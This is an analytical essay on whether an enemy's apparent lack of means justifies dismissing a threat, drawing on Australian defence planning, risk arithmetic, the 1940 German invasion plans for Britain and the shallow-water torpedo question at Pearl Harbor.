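# Does a lack of logistics justify dismissing a catastrophic threat?

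## How the feasibility argument works

A feasibility argument holds that a threat can be set aside because the hostile actor lacks something the attack would need, such as ships, missiles, uranium, trained staff or a factory. Military planners rely on this argument when they decide which attacks to prepare for. It also comes up in disputes over whether terrorists could build a nuclear or biological weapon and over what AI systems could do to people. The argument is often correct, but people have also made it shortly before some famous defeats.

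The Australian government published an unusually complete version of this argument in a 1987 defence white paper (a public statement of policy), available online from the Australian Department of Defence (2021). An assault on Australia would take ships, aircraft and transportable forces that no country in the region had. The equipment is among the most expensive a military can buy. A country could not hide the purchase, and would then need many years to learn to use the equipment in an assault. Australia would see this and use the time to enlarge its own forces. The government therefore kept its readiest forces for smaller threats, and kept only a base of skills from which it could build an army to fight a large invasion.

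### The terms

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what means. For example, a neighbour invading Australia and the same neighbour harassing remote northern towns are separate threat models, and the second requires far fewer means. A prerequisite is anything an actor must have for a given attack to succeed, whether material, transport, skill, money or access. A substitute route is another way to cause the same harm without the missing prerequisite.

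Analysts of terrorism usually divide a threat into intent and capability. *Threats and Challenges to Homeland Security* defines intent as the will to perform an act and capability as the resources, including intellectual ones, to accomplish it. A useful third heading is opportunity, the circumstances that bring a willing and able actor within reach of the target. The Australian planners of 1987 had a reason to doubt an attack under each heading. Australia had no dispute serious enough to fight over (intent). No nearby country had the necessary fleet (capability). An attacker would probably first have to secure bases in the islands to the north, which looked unlikely (opportunity).

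A feasibility argument is about capability, and sometimes about opportunity. Much of its appeal is that it does not depend on knowing anyone's motives, which can change quickly, as Dibb and Brabin-Smith, both former senior officials of the Australian defence department, point out in *Deterrence through denial* (2021). A government can turn hostile within months, which is less time than it would need to build an amphibious fleet.

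Warning time runs from the first visible sign that an actor is acquiring a prerequisite to the moment the actor can use it. A defender can err by dismissing a real threat (a miss) or by preparing for one that isn't real (a false alarm). These errors are the ends of a scale, and Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning can succeed or fail by degrees. For example, a government that expects a raid and gets an invasion has only partly missed the threat, because it did expect an attack.

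### The four steps, and how each can fail

With P standing for the prerequisite, the argument runs:

1. The attack needs P.
2. The actor lacks P.
3. The actor cannot get P before the defender would notice and respond.
4. So the defender can set the scenario aside.

Step 1 fails when only one route requires P. Before the battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the French garrison felt sure that it had nothing to fear from the guns of the Viet Minh, the Vietnamese army fighting French rule. The garrison's artillery commander had assured it of this, according to History Revealed's *Dien Bien Phu how battle split Vietnam*. An article in Small Wars Journal explains that French analysts thought about supply in terms of machines, while the Viet Minh used people. Nearly 50,000 porters and hundreds of thousands of civilians moved the supplies, including heavy artillery, over very rough country with the help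 of reinforced bicycles. In effect, the analysts treated mechanised transport as the prerequisite, although any transport that could move the supplies was enough.

One could guard against this by describing P by its function ("some way of moving heavy guns") instead of by the familiar tool. That makes step 1 safer but step 2 harder to establish, since the defender now has to rule out all the many ways of moving a gun. Anyone who wants both steps to be secure must first study the substitute routes in depth.

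Step 1 can also fail because P is needed for a larger aim than the actor has. The Australian planners recognised that a neighbour seeking a concession in some dispute could harass remote settlements, offshore rigs and coastal shipping without needing to conquer anything. It could continue almost indefinitely while Australia spent far more on responding than the attacker spent on attacking. The means for such a campaign already existed in the region, and the distances and empty country that would exhaust an invader would also strain the defenders. The planners therefore used the feasibility argument only against invasion, and the government gave priority to the smaller threats.

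Step 2 can go wrong because the defender may misjudge what the actor has. How strongly the absence of any sign of P suggests that the actor lacks P depends on what P is. A fleet of landing ships can't be hidden for long, so failing to see one is good evidence that it doesn't exist, but failing to see a skill or a copied document is hardly any evidence. An actor can also get what it lacks from others. The white paper said that a neighbour might expand its forces with outside help, but that anyone was unlikely to give a regional adversary the satellite or long-range radar information it would need to hunt shipping in the open ocean. Because this was a judgement about third parties, it was less certain than a count of ships. The same Small Wars Journal article describes Chinese aid as decisive at Dien Bien Phu.

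A careful defender should not necessarily assume the worst about hidden holdings. Dibb and Brabin-Smith warn that analysts and defence planners tend to overestimate a potential enemy's capacity, and especially its freedom of choice. Such overestimates lead to false alarms and to budgets based on them.

Before step 3, it matters what kind of lack the argument relies on. Some lacks are physical. A ship cannot cross land, and no amount of money or practice will change that. But most lacks cited in a typical feasibility argument are of stock, skill or organisation, which an actor can change given time and a reason to. People sometimes mistake one kind for the other. In 1940 the French gave the approaches through the Ardennes forest the lowest priority in their defences because, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France* recounts, they considered the forest "impenetrable". Getting an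 army through it was difficult, but that was a problem of organisation, and German armour came through that May. Even a real physical barrier can lose its protective value. The Asian mainland is almost 3,000 kilometres from Australia, but that distance offers less protection against a long-range missile than it did against a troopship.

Step 3 compares two lengths of time, and the result depends on more than how fast the attacker prepares. Suppose an actor needs ten years to build P and the defender needs six years to respond. If the first sign is visible in year one, the defender has about three years to spare. If the first sign comes in year seven, the defender has three years of warning but needs six. The argument fails in the second case even though the attacker is no faster.

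Later changes in the Australian doctrine show how the comparison can shift. By Dibb and Brabin-Smith's account, Australian planning assumed at least ten years' warning of a major attack for most of half a century. As late as 2016, another white paper implied that no such attack was likely for twenty years. The Australian Department of Defence's *2020 Defence Strategic Update* (2020) dropped the ten-year assumption, on the grounds that regional forces had grown and could deploy faster, and that missiles and offensive cyber capabilities had shortened the time available. Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy* notes that the government has kept to that view since. Britain similarly planned between the wars on having no major war for ten years, and the Lowy Institute recalls that it quietly let the rule lapse in November 1933.

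No invasion of Australia came, so the ten-year assumption was not proved wrong. But it did expire, and this seems to be a general feature of step 3. Its truth depends on what is in other people's shipyards and arsenals, so somebody has to keep checking. The 2020 definition also measures warning time from a different point, when the defender has established the adversary's intent. The difference matters when an actor already owns P for some other purpose. A country may build long-range missiles to deter one rival and later fall out with another. The second rival then gets no further warning from the building programme, and has only the time the country takes to change its mind and give orders.

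Step 3 also requires the defender to act on the warning signs as well as notice them. Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, collects cases in which leaders had ample warning and did not act on it. Stalin had abundant signs of the German attack of June 1941 but believed he could avert it by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* adds the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. American intelligence produced clear warnings each time, but they did not fit the policies the leadership was pursuing. Leaders often hold back because a military response might worsen the crisis, and sometimes they are right to worry. Betts does not attribute their inaction to stupidity, according to Dibb and Brabin-Smith's summary of his view. Still, a defender who relies on warning should include the months of hesitation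 in the response time.

### From "unlikely" to "ignore"

If the first three steps hold up reasonably well, they show that the attack is improbable, but step 4 requires more than that. The strategist Thomas Schelling described how planners come to dismiss a threat in a foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). A contingency they have not considered looks strange to them, what looks strange seems improbable, and "what is improbable need not be considered seriously". The Australian planners, by contrast, found major attack a remote possibility but wrote that planning could not ignore it, because the consequences would be so severe.

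Whether an improbable attack deserves money is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let a precaution cost C a year, and let L be the loss it guards against. If the precaution lowers the yearly probability of the loss by an amount d, it saves d × L a year on average. It is worth buying when

d × L > C, which is the same as d > C/L.

Take a loss of $100 billion and a precaution that costs $10 million a year. C/L is then one in 10,000.

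In the first case, the feasibility argument is good, and the probability of the attack is one in 100,000 a year. A precaution that costs $10 million would save only $1 million a year on average, even if it worked perfectly, so the defender is right to dismiss the threat.

In the second case, the actor lacks P but could find a way around it, and the probability of an attack is one in 1,000 a year. Most people would call that very unlikely too, and a century would pass without an attack about nine times in ten. But a precaution that halves the risk lowers the annual probability by one in 2,000, which is worth $50 million a year, five times what the precaution costs. Dismissing the threat is therefore a mistake, though a defender who does so will probably retire before an attack reveals it.

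The calculation applies to a specific precaution at a specific cost. Spending $10 million would be wrong in the first case, but suppose an analyst costing $100,000 a year could watch for signs that the actor was acquiring P. C/L then falls to one in a million. If this monitoring removed a fifth of the risk, it would save $200,000 a year on average, twice what it costs. Setting the scenario aside can therefore mean buying no defences but continuing to monitor the actor. Monitoring is usually the last thing to cut, because step 3 relies on someone noticing such signs.

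The argument itself may also be wrong. Suppose the defender is 90 per cent confident in the reasoning that gave one in 100,000, and allows a 10 per cent chance of having overlooked a substitute route, in which case the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or roughly one in 9,200. That is just above the threshold, so a perfect precaution at $10 million would now be narrowly worth buying. More than nine-tenths of this probability comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. A very small probability from a feasibility argument is therefore of little use unless confidence in the argument's steps is very high.

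This arithmetic has two limits. First, it treats losses as averages. IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)* reprints an example from the US Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon, in which a measure lowers the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of 20 million people. The measure saves 20 lives a year on average, worth $100 million at $5 million a life. Preventing a one-in-a-million yearly chance that all 20 million die together is also worth $100 million by this calculation, but plenty of people would pay more for that than to avoid twenty scattered deaths. Second, C/L shrinks as L grows, so for a large enough loss almost any story with a nonzero probability will justify some spending, and the arithmetic gives a defender no way to decide which of those stories to believe.

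### For and against

The best general case for the feasibility argument begins with limited attention. People can imagine far more attacks than anyone can prepare for, and attention given to one is unavailable for the rest. The Australian planners began their chapter on priorities with the demands on the country's resources for this reason. Most imagined attacks also fail on practicalities. They need a truck that nobody has hired, or a specialist who would have to be persuaded to help, and the person imagining them has overlooked this. Asking what the actor would need, and whether the actor has it, is a quick way to rule out many of them. It also directs attention to things that a defender can often observe.

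But an attacker chooses the route and, unlike a flood, responds to defenses by looking for the weakest point. This has divided specialists in probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers developed to calculate how often complex systems fail. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended its use for terrorism. A common formula for terrorism risk multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the consequences. A successful feasibility argument sets the probability of success to zero, which makes the calculated risk zero.

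Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that the attacker may respond to the defender's estimates. In one of their examples, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely based on technical difficulty. An attacker who understands the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. He picks the middle one. As a result of the ranking, the attacks that the experts considered most likely now have a probability of zero.

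Secrecy would not fully solve the problem, because the attacker can also learn things that the defender does not know. Brown and Cox give an example with two attacks. A has a 30 per cent chance of success and B has a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts either toll to 200,000. An attacker who knows only these odds should choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B. But if the attacker can first find out whether B would work, four times in ten he learns that it would not, and turns to A. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000 because it also reduces the toll when he uses A.

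The US National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequences as a sensible way to break down the problem, but rejected multiplying them together to calculate the risk of terrorism.

Not all of Brown and Cox's numbers support the objection. If the attacker can research both plans thoroughly, he sometimes learns that neither would work, and the probability that he attacks drops from 100 to 72 per cent. An attacker who discovers that he lacks a prerequisite may therefore not attack. If his research can shift the odds only a little, say to 40 or 80 per cent for B and 25 or 35 per cent for A, then B remains the better choice whatever he finds, and the defender who ignored A was right. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on how much the attacker can find out before committing himself,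 which the defender seldom knows.

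## Germany's plan to invade Britain in 1940

In July 1940, with France defeated, Hitler ordered his three services to plan an invasion of southern England, code-named Operation Sea Lion. The fleet gathered but never sailed. Hitler postponed the operation on 17 September, and on 12 October he gave up on landing that year. Basil Collier's *The Defense of the United Kingdom* (1957), the British official history, draws on German records in which the planners listed many shortages, of which boats were not the main one.

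### What the crossing needed

The German army first planned to cross the Channel as if it were a wide river. Collier's chapter *Operation 'SEALION'* describes a July plan to land thirteen divisions between Ramsgate in Kent and Lyme Bay in the south-west. About 90,000 men with nearly 650 tanks would land first, and another 160,000 would follow with most of the guns and vehicles. The navy calculated that moving the second group in one trip would take two million tons of shipping, which it did not have and could not have fitted into the ports. It would need about ten days to move them. General Halder, the army's chief of staff, replied that in that case "we can throw away the whole plan of an invasion". The two staffs eventually settled on nine divisions and a shorter front, roughly from Folkestone to Brighton.

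Germany then found most of the vessels. It requisitioned about a third of its own merchant fleet, nearly all its large tugs and the trawlers still fishing, and accepted the resulting loss of food, coal and iron ore. The later figures in this table come from another of Collier's chapters, *The Invasion Risk*. The July estimate was for the larger, thirteen-division plan.

| Vessels | Navy's estimate of need, July | Total requisitioned by 4 September | Lost or damaged by 21 September |
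|---|---|---|---|
| Transports | 155 | 168 | 21 |
| Barges | 1,722 | 1,910 | 214 |
| Tugs | 471 | 419 | 5 |
| Motor-boats | 1,161 | 1,600 | 3 |

Germany also had to protect its invasion barges from a much stronger Royal Navy. In late May, the British estimated that Germany could deploy at most two battle-cruisers, two old battleships, five or six cruisers and perhaps ten destroyers. In early July, according to Collier's *After Dunkirk*, Britain had five battleships and battle-cruisers, an aircraft carrier, eleven cruisers and eighty destroyers in or near home waters. Germany could not build enough warships in a summer to close that gap. Its naval staff hoped instead to send the barges down a narrow lane with minefields, submarines and aircraft guarding the sides. By mid-September the German air force, the Luftwaffe, had done little damage to the British fleet, so the barges would have to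 rely almost entirely on the mines, which the naval staff did not think could ever be enough.

All the German services agreed that they needed control of the air over the crossing. On 7 September the Luftwaffe had roughly 950 serviceable bombers and dive-bombers and 800 fighters facing southern England. This was a formidable force, but it had not beaten the Royal Air Force (RAF). On 15 September it lost sixty aircraft. Meanwhile, British bombers were sinking barges in the Channel ports.

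Moon and tide suited a landing from 19 to 27 September and not again until 8 October. The navy needed ten days' notice to sweep British mines and lay its own, so a landing on 21 September, the earliest practical date, required a preliminary order on the 11th. Hitler put off the decision on the 11th and again on the 14th. He postponed the whole operation on the 17th, with the air battle unwon and no long spell of good weather forecast.

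### What British leaders believed, and what they did

British opinion was divided. The Air Staff held that a seaborne invasion was "not a practicable operation of war" unless the Germans first defeated Fighter Command, the RAF's fighter force. Admiral Forbes, who commanded the Home Fleet, largely agreed. The Naval Staff was more cautious, estimating in July that small craft might land 12,000 men by surprise between the Wash and Dover, and that fifty ships from German harbours might land 50,000 further north in thick weather. The British army had left some 600 tanks and more than a thousand field guns in France, and would have struggled against a much smaller force than the Germans were planning to send.

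The government sent tanks abroad anyway. On 10 August General Dill, the head of the army, gave Churchill a list of reinforcements for Egypt, where the British expected an Italian attack. The list included three regiments of tanks, 48 anti-tank guns and 48 field guns, and the convoy sailed on 22 August, according to the historian Gary Sheffield in RUSI's *The Battle of Britain*. The anti-tank guns were equal to about a tenth of those left at home at the end of the month. Sheffield concludes that this was either a reckless gamble or a sign of great confidence that the navy and air force could stop an invasion. He favours the second reading, and notes that the main argument was over the convoy's route.

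Ministers agreed, on the strength of the feasibility argument, that Egypt could have some of the tanks, but they kept strengthening the coast and watching the Channel. About 150,000 civilians were already building defences by the third week of June, and by September the country had hundreds more field and anti-tank guns than in June. Aircraft photographed the Channel ports, and 200 to 300 patrol vessels were at sea at any time from the Wash to Sussex.

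This watch produced both good warning and a false alarm. Photographs showed no barges at Ostend on 28 August, eighteen on the 31st and 270 on 7 September. Intelligence officers noticed that moon and tide would favour a landing between the 8th and 10th, and advised that invasion might be imminent. On the evening of the 7th, army headquarters sent the code-word "Cromwell", ordering troops to battle stations. The army had no stage of readiness between eight hours' notice and immediate action, so the signal implied more certainty than anyone had. Some Home Guard commanders rang church bells, and people mistakenly reported parachutists. The German fleet would not be ready for another twelve days, and Hitler had given no order to sail.

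In autumn, the comparison between warning time and response time was clearer. The Admiralty moved more than half of the light naval forces guarding against invasion back to protecting merchant ships. The Chiefs of Staff expected to see new German preparations at least some weeks before a fleet could sail, and the ships could return in five to seven days. The same reasoning did not work for troops. In the spring of 1941, the Chiefs observed that Germany could always concentrate for an invasion faster than Britain could bring divisions home from overseas, and they recommended that no more armoured units leave for the time being. By this standard, sending tanks in the August convoy was riskier than moving the destroyers later, because Britain could not have brought the tanks back in time.

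The British also overestimated the largest air force Germany could assemble. In the same review the Chiefs thought Germany might conceivably muster 14,000 aircraft for an all-out attempt. The Luftwaffe had about 5,000 on all fronts, a third of them unserviceable, and Collier doubts that even the most desperate use of reserves and training units would have brought the total to half the British figure. The Chiefs' estimate of the likely force was reasonable, but they had little to check their worst case against.

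Leaders' public warnings are a poor guide to what they privately believe. In an interview with the broadcaster Laurence Rees, *Was Britain in 1940 at risk from a German invasion?*, the historian Andrew Roberts argues that Churchill thought invasion possible in June. After October, Roberts says, Churchill knew from decoded signals that Hitler had shelved the plan, but he played up the danger because fear helped unite the country.

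### The Sandhurst war game

In 1974 Paddy Griffith, a military historian who taught at Sandhurst, the British army's officer academy, ran a war game to find out what would have happened if the fleet had sailed. *My latest book* (2021), an announcement of Griffith's collected papers on the game, reports that the players and umpires included combat veterans with senior command experience, among them the German fighter ace Adolf Galland. According to StrategyPage's *Wargaming Seelöwe*, the organisers kept the players apart and let them communicate only through simulated signals, so each side had to act on partial and sometimes false reports.

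Griffith's team first had to get the German players to launch the invasion. The team assumed that the Luftwaffe had kept attacking airfields after 7 September instead of switching to daytime raids on London. It then gave the German players inflated claims of British losses, so that the players would wrongly believe they were close to winning control of the air.

In the 1974 Sandhurst wargame, the sea was too rough to cross for the first two days of game time. On 22 September about 80,000 infantry and 8,000 airborne troops landed. They lost few vessels crossing, advanced a dozen miles and took the ports of Folkestone and Newhaven. At dawn on the 24th, 17 cruisers and 57 destroyers caught the follow-up convoys before they reached the beaches and sank about two-thirds of the barges. The troops ashore ran low on ammunition and surrendered on the 28th. All six senior umpires, three British and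 three German, judged the invasion a failure. The finer details may be unreliable. A forum post, *Operation Sea Lion (1974 Sandhurst Wargame)*, warns that the widely copied summary follows a dramatised book by Richard Cox and does not fully match the magazine report published at the time.

It is hard for a game played thirty-four years later to recreate what the commanders of 1940 didn't know. The organisers' large map showed the English coast only from Portsmouth to Ipswich, and Griffith complained that the British team could tell from one look at it that the landing would come in Kent. His umpires had been working hard to make a landing elsewhere seem plausible. The real commanders might have learned the same thing from codebreaking. The British players used the hint, and the two days of bad weather, to bring up four more divisions. The designers also knew less about the German shipping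 plans than later historians do, and they held back the follow-up convoys by a day or more, which gave the Royal Navy time to arrive.

In a note reproduced in Rocky Mountain Navy's *Paddy Griffith's Reflections on #Wargames* (2022), Griffith wrote that a historical game can reveal factors that must have mattered but that written accounts leave out. He also wrote that the results of games meant to predict the future "should never be relied upon". Curry (2020), in *Professional wargaming*, re-examined a sample of declassified games going back to 1896 and found significant errors, though he still considers them valuable. The Sandhurst game was played only once, so it cannot give the probability that the invasion would have failed. It is better evidence of how the invasion might have failed. The first landing went rather well for the Germans, but they then had trouble supplying it.

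Interviewed by Rees in *Was there ever really any prospect of the Germans invading Britain*, the historian Adam Tooze makes a similar point from the German side. He doubts that Germany could have landed much armour or kept it fuelled, and notes how hard the Allies found this in 1944 with far greater resources.

### Air power or sea power

Collier writes that the issue "was decided not at sea but in the air". He concedes that even if the Luftwaffe had won, Hitler might have hesitated to send transports through waters the German fleet did not control, but thinks Hitler would more likely have taken the chance. Other historians, such as Anthony Cumming, credit the Royal Navy and argue that warships could have survived air attack well enough to destroy the barges. Robert Forczyk is much less confident that the navy could have intercepted them. Sheffield calls the dispute a false one. He is persuaded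 that the navy could have won alone, but it might have lost destroyers that Britain badly needed in the Atlantic and the Mediterranean.

The answer matters for the feasibility argument because, if Germany lacked two separate prerequisites and either gap was fatal, the British could have been wrong about one and still been safe. *Operation Sealion*, a master's thesis in mathematics at the University of York (Bura, 2022), suggests that the two were not so separate. Using war games, Bura estimated that Germany could have laid about 20 per cent of its planned mines if the Luftwaffe had won the air battle by a small margin, and about 75 per cent if it had won by a very large one. He then simulated three days of crossings by some 120,000 troops many times, varying uncertain quantities such as the effectiveness of destroyers.

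In Bura's simulation, too few troops got ashore after the narrow German victory in the air. After the overwhelming one, a large army could have landed, and the effectiveness of the minefields mattered more than anything else. Control of the air let Germany lay mines, which partly made up for its weakness at sea. These results depend on the ranges Bura assumed for quantities nobody ever measured, and the simulation doesn't cover what would have happened after the landings. Still, they give some support to both camps, since the Royal Navy was an adequate safeguard in the model unless the RAF had lost very badly.

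### Why the argument was strong here

The invasion fleet had to wait in harbours that British aircraft could photograph. Germany collected its barges in weeks because they already existed and it only had to acquire them, whereas a battle fleet takes years to build. A planner could therefore have relied on Germany's shortage of warships for the rest of the war, but not on the shortage of barges in July, which was over by September.

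Germany also had no good alternative route for landing an army. It had set aside a parachute division and an airborne division for the operation, but British planners considered infantry without field guns or transport relatively harmless. However, the argument against Sea Lion did not apply to other ways of defeating Britain. Forbes expected Germany to try to cut Britain's sea communications with aircraft and submarines, and Hermann Göring, who commanded the Luftwaffe, believed that his bombers could force a decision without a landing.

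Germany lacked control of the air because Fighter Command kept denying it, losing many pilots in the process, whereas its lack of a battle fleet didn't depend on continued British fighting. If the British government had treated the argument that an invasion was infeasible as a reason to send its fighters to Egypt along with the tanks, the argument would no longer have been true.

Some writers go further and claim that Hitler never meant to invade, in which case Germany's shortages do little to explain why no invasion took place. The historian Richard Overy calls this claim nonsense in another of Rees's interviews, *To what extent in 1940 was Britain genuinely at risk of defeat?*. He accepts that the plans were half-hearted and the operation extremely difficult, but thinks a victory with few losses would have suited Hitler very well. Hitler's conduct in September fits this view, because he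 kept postponing the decision while the Luftwaffe might still win, and he would have had little reason to do so if the plan were only a bluff.

### The selection problem

The literature on surprise contains few cases like this one, mainly because of how cases come to be studied, not how often they happen. When a government wrongly dismisses a threat and people die, inquiries and books follow, as they did after Pearl Harbor, but a correct dismissal leaves no disaster to investigate. Readers can use Betts's collection of surprise attacks, for example, to study how warning fails, but not how often, because it leaves out the attacks that never came.

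The distortion can be large. Suppose governments dismiss 1,000 threats as infeasible and are wrong about ten of them. If historians write about all ten mistakes but only ten of the correct dismissals, someone who reads all twenty accounts will conclude that such dismissals are wrong half the time, when they are wrong 1% of the time.

It would be a mistake, though, to apply the one-in-a-hundred rate to a serious enemy. Suppose that in 900 of those cases the actor never wanted to attack. The dismissals were correct, but the reasoning about ships or missiles was never tested. All ten failures then fall among the 100 cases with a willing attacker, a rate of one in ten. Real planners know neither number, and they rarely learn whether a quiet year means that the enemy could not attack or did not want to.

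Sea Lion left a record only because Germany went as far as requisitioning 1,900 barges before giving up. When people correctly dismiss a threat, usually nobody has begun preparing the attack, so there are no photographs of a fleet or postponement orders to find afterwards.

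## Shallow water and torpedoes at Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at its base in Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. A Navy Court of Inquiry reported in 1944 that torpedoes dropped from aircraft did "by far the greatest portion" of the damage to ships (reprinted in Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack, 1946). No ship in the harbour had a net around it to stop torpedoes. American admirals had considered nets several times in the preceding year and decided against them, partly because they thought the harbour was too shallow for torpedoes dropped from aircraft.

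A torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges well below its running depth before its rudders can bring it back up. In a shallow harbour, it may bury itself in the mud first. An attacker therefore needs water deeper than the plunge, or a way to make the plunge shallower.

### What the admirals wrote

The admirals took up the question after British aircraft torpedoed battleships at anchor in the Italian port of Taranto on the night of 11 November 1940. Eleven days later, Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, wrote to the fleet commander, Admiral James Richardson, that his concern for the fleet in Pearl Harbor, "already great, has become even greater" (reproduced in ibiblio's *Pearl Harbor Attack*). Richardson did not want torpedo nets. In the United States Fleet's *Situation Concerning the Security of the Fleet*, a letter of 7 January 1941, he objected that they would hinder large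 ships and the take-off of patrol aircraft. He also thought an attack improbable and doubted that enemy carriers could get close enough in wartime, but he did not mention the depth of the water.

On 15 February, Stark wrote to Richardson's successor, Admiral Husband Kimmel. His letter, *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks, Pearl Harbor* (Navy Department, 1941), put the minimum depth for a successful torpedo drop at 75 feet and the desirable depth at 150. He concluded that the harbour's relatively shallow water limited the need for nets. He also objected that the harbour was congested and that ships needed room to manoeuvre and to leave at short notice. The existing nets were expensive and extremely heavy, took a long time to lay, and needed about 200 yards of space for their moorings. Stark hoped for a light net that crews could lay and remove quickly, and he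 asked for Kimmel's recommendation.

Kimmel (1941), in *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks, Pearl Harbor*, replied in a single sentence on 12 March, recommending that "no A/T [anti-torpedo] nets be supplied this area" until a light net existed. On 20 March, Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district around the base, also advised against nets, partly because the harbour was 45 feet deep.

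Four months later, on 13 June, Stark's office corrected the 75-foot figure in the Navy Department's *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks* (1941), a letter signed by Rear Admiral Royal Ingersoll. Ingersoll reported that American and British torpedoes had sometimes plunged "considerably less than 75 feet" and then run very well, so nobody could assume that any particular depth made an anchorage safe. But he added that an attack in ten fathoms (60 feet) or more was "much more likely". The letter went to Bloch, among others, with a copy to Kimmel. Their ships lay in 45 feet of water, so they could have read it as a warning or as a reassurance.

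According to the Navy Court, the correction did not change the navy's view of nets for Pearl Harbor. The navy also considered barrage balloons and smoke, but balloons would have obstructed American aircraft and strong winds would have blown the smoke away. Kimmel thought a submarine attack was the most likely kind of surprise attack, and a net across the harbour entrance could stop a torpedo coming in from the sea. The berths inside the harbour were still unprotected in December.

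### Dakar and Taranto

A British attack seven months before Stark's February letter should have cast doubt on his minimum depth for torpedo attacks. In July 1940, torpedo aircraft from the carrier *Hermes* attacked the French battleship *Richelieu* at Dakar in West Africa. Richardson's memoirs quote a charted depth of 7 fathoms (42 feet) where the aircraft dropped their torpedoes, three feet less than at Pearl Harbor.

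Other accounts agree that the water was shallow but don't give a depth. Papers Past's *List to Port*, a newspaper report from that month, places the *Richelieu* "at anchor in shallow water". According to navyhistory.au, the British first dropped depth charges under her stern, but the water was too shallow for them to explode, and torpedo bombers then damaged the stern. Time's *Daring at Dakar* reports that the charges exploded and the ship was destroyed, but she survived and later served alongside the British. Fully loaded, the *Richelieu* drew about 32 feet, which fits a depth of 42 feet. Charts usually give depths at low tide, so the actual depth may have been a few feet greater. The 42-foot figure is therefore plausible, and the water would have to have been more than 30 feet deeper to meet Stark's minimum.

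In the February letter, Stark discussed surrounding a few berths with nets in harbours "not protected by relatively shallow water". He gave the double nets around the *Richelieu* at Dakar as an extreme example, then noted that the water there was "very shallow". He did not mention that British aircraft had torpedoed the ship at Dakar, or ask why the French would net a battleship in water that supposedly protected it.

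He put the depth at Taranto at 14 to 15 fathoms, or 84 to 90 feet, which met the minimum. In June, Ingersoll thought several torpedoes might have been dropped in slightly shallower water, at 11 or 12 fathoms, or 66 to 72 feet. Some later writers say the water at Taranto was no more than 42 feet deep. They also say the British kept the plunge shallow with a wire that unwound from a drum as the torpedo fell and controlled its angle of entry.

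The Navy Court nevertheless excused the mistake. It held that the best professional opinion in the United States and Britain before December 1941 was that such an attack was impracticable. The court was thinking of the short approach at Pearl Harbor as well as the depth, but its claim about British opinion is hard to reconcile with the British attack at Dakar.

### How Japan made the plunge shallower

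Japan's standard aerial torpedo, the Type 91, entered service in 1931. Its designers added wooden plates to the tail fins in 1936. The plates steadied the torpedo in the air so that it entered the water at the right angle, and they broke off on impact.

The torpedo still tended to roll as it fell. This put its depth and steering rudders in the wrong positions, so it could run off course or dive to the bottom. In spring 1941 engineers at the Yokosuka naval arsenal invented a controller that counteracted the roll, and final tests began in August. Meanwhile, pilots practised low, slow drops, and experienced crews reportedly learned to keep the plunge within 10 metres (about 33 feet). Much of this history is poorly documented, and the 10-metre figure may be approximate.

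| Depth of water or plunge | Feet |
|---|---|
| Stark's desirable depth, February 1941 | 150 |
| Taranto, Stark's figure | 84–90 |
| Stark's minimum, February 1941 | 75 |
| Depth above which Ingersoll thought attack "much more likely", June 1941 | 60 |
| Pearl Harbor, Bloch's figure | 45 |
| Dakar, charted depth in Richardson's memoirs | 42 |
| Japanese plunge with trained crews, late 1941 | about 33 |

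The last stage of development took roughly half a year, though it built on a decade of work. When Stark wrote in February, the Japanese navy may not have had a torpedo that would run reliably in Pearl Harbor. His conclusion could have been correct then and still have become wrong by autumn, even though the harbour itself hadn't changed.

American officers had little chance of seeing this happen. The US naval attaché in Tokyo had to notify the Japanese navy before leaving the city, and the Japanese watched him so closely that he could not find out how many ships they were building. Aerial photographs could show the German barges of 1940 but not a new part inside a torpedo, so Pearl Harbor's commanders had practically no warning that the Japanese had met this prerequisite.

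### Two mistakes about one number

Stark based his minimum depth on what American torpedoes could do. Richardson wrote in his memoirs that his staff had no intelligence of a Japanese torpedo that could run in 35 to 45 feet of water. He admitted that it had been wrong to assume that an attack impossible with American torpedoes was also impossible with Japanese ones, and thought he should have pressed for an independent investigation.

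The performance of American torpedoes was weak evidence of what was possible, because it depended on which problems the navy had tried to solve. Japan was planning to attack a fleet in 45 feet of water, so it had a strong reason to limit how deep its torpedoes plunged. The United States had less reason to. A navy that knows nothing about the enemy's equipment can reasonably start with its own, since the same physics applies to both and the test results are available. But even in June, when Ingersoll withdrew the minimum depth, he cited only American and British torpedoes.

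The word "minimum" was also misleading, because shallower water mostly increased the number of torpedoes that would fail rather than ruling out an attack. Japan sent forty torpedo planes. If half of their torpedoes had stuck in the mud, the other twenty could still have done terrible damage. A defender needs to know the depth at which an attack stops being worth trying, which may be much shallower than the depth at which torpedoes work reliably.

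The second mistake was administrative. In February Stark had asked Kimmel and the district commandants for recommendations, and Bloch had given the harbor's depth as one reason for advising against nets. Bloch received a correction on that point in June, but Ingersoll did not ask anyone to reconsider the earlier advice. The decision against nets stayed in force because nobody was responsible for reviewing it when the information changed.

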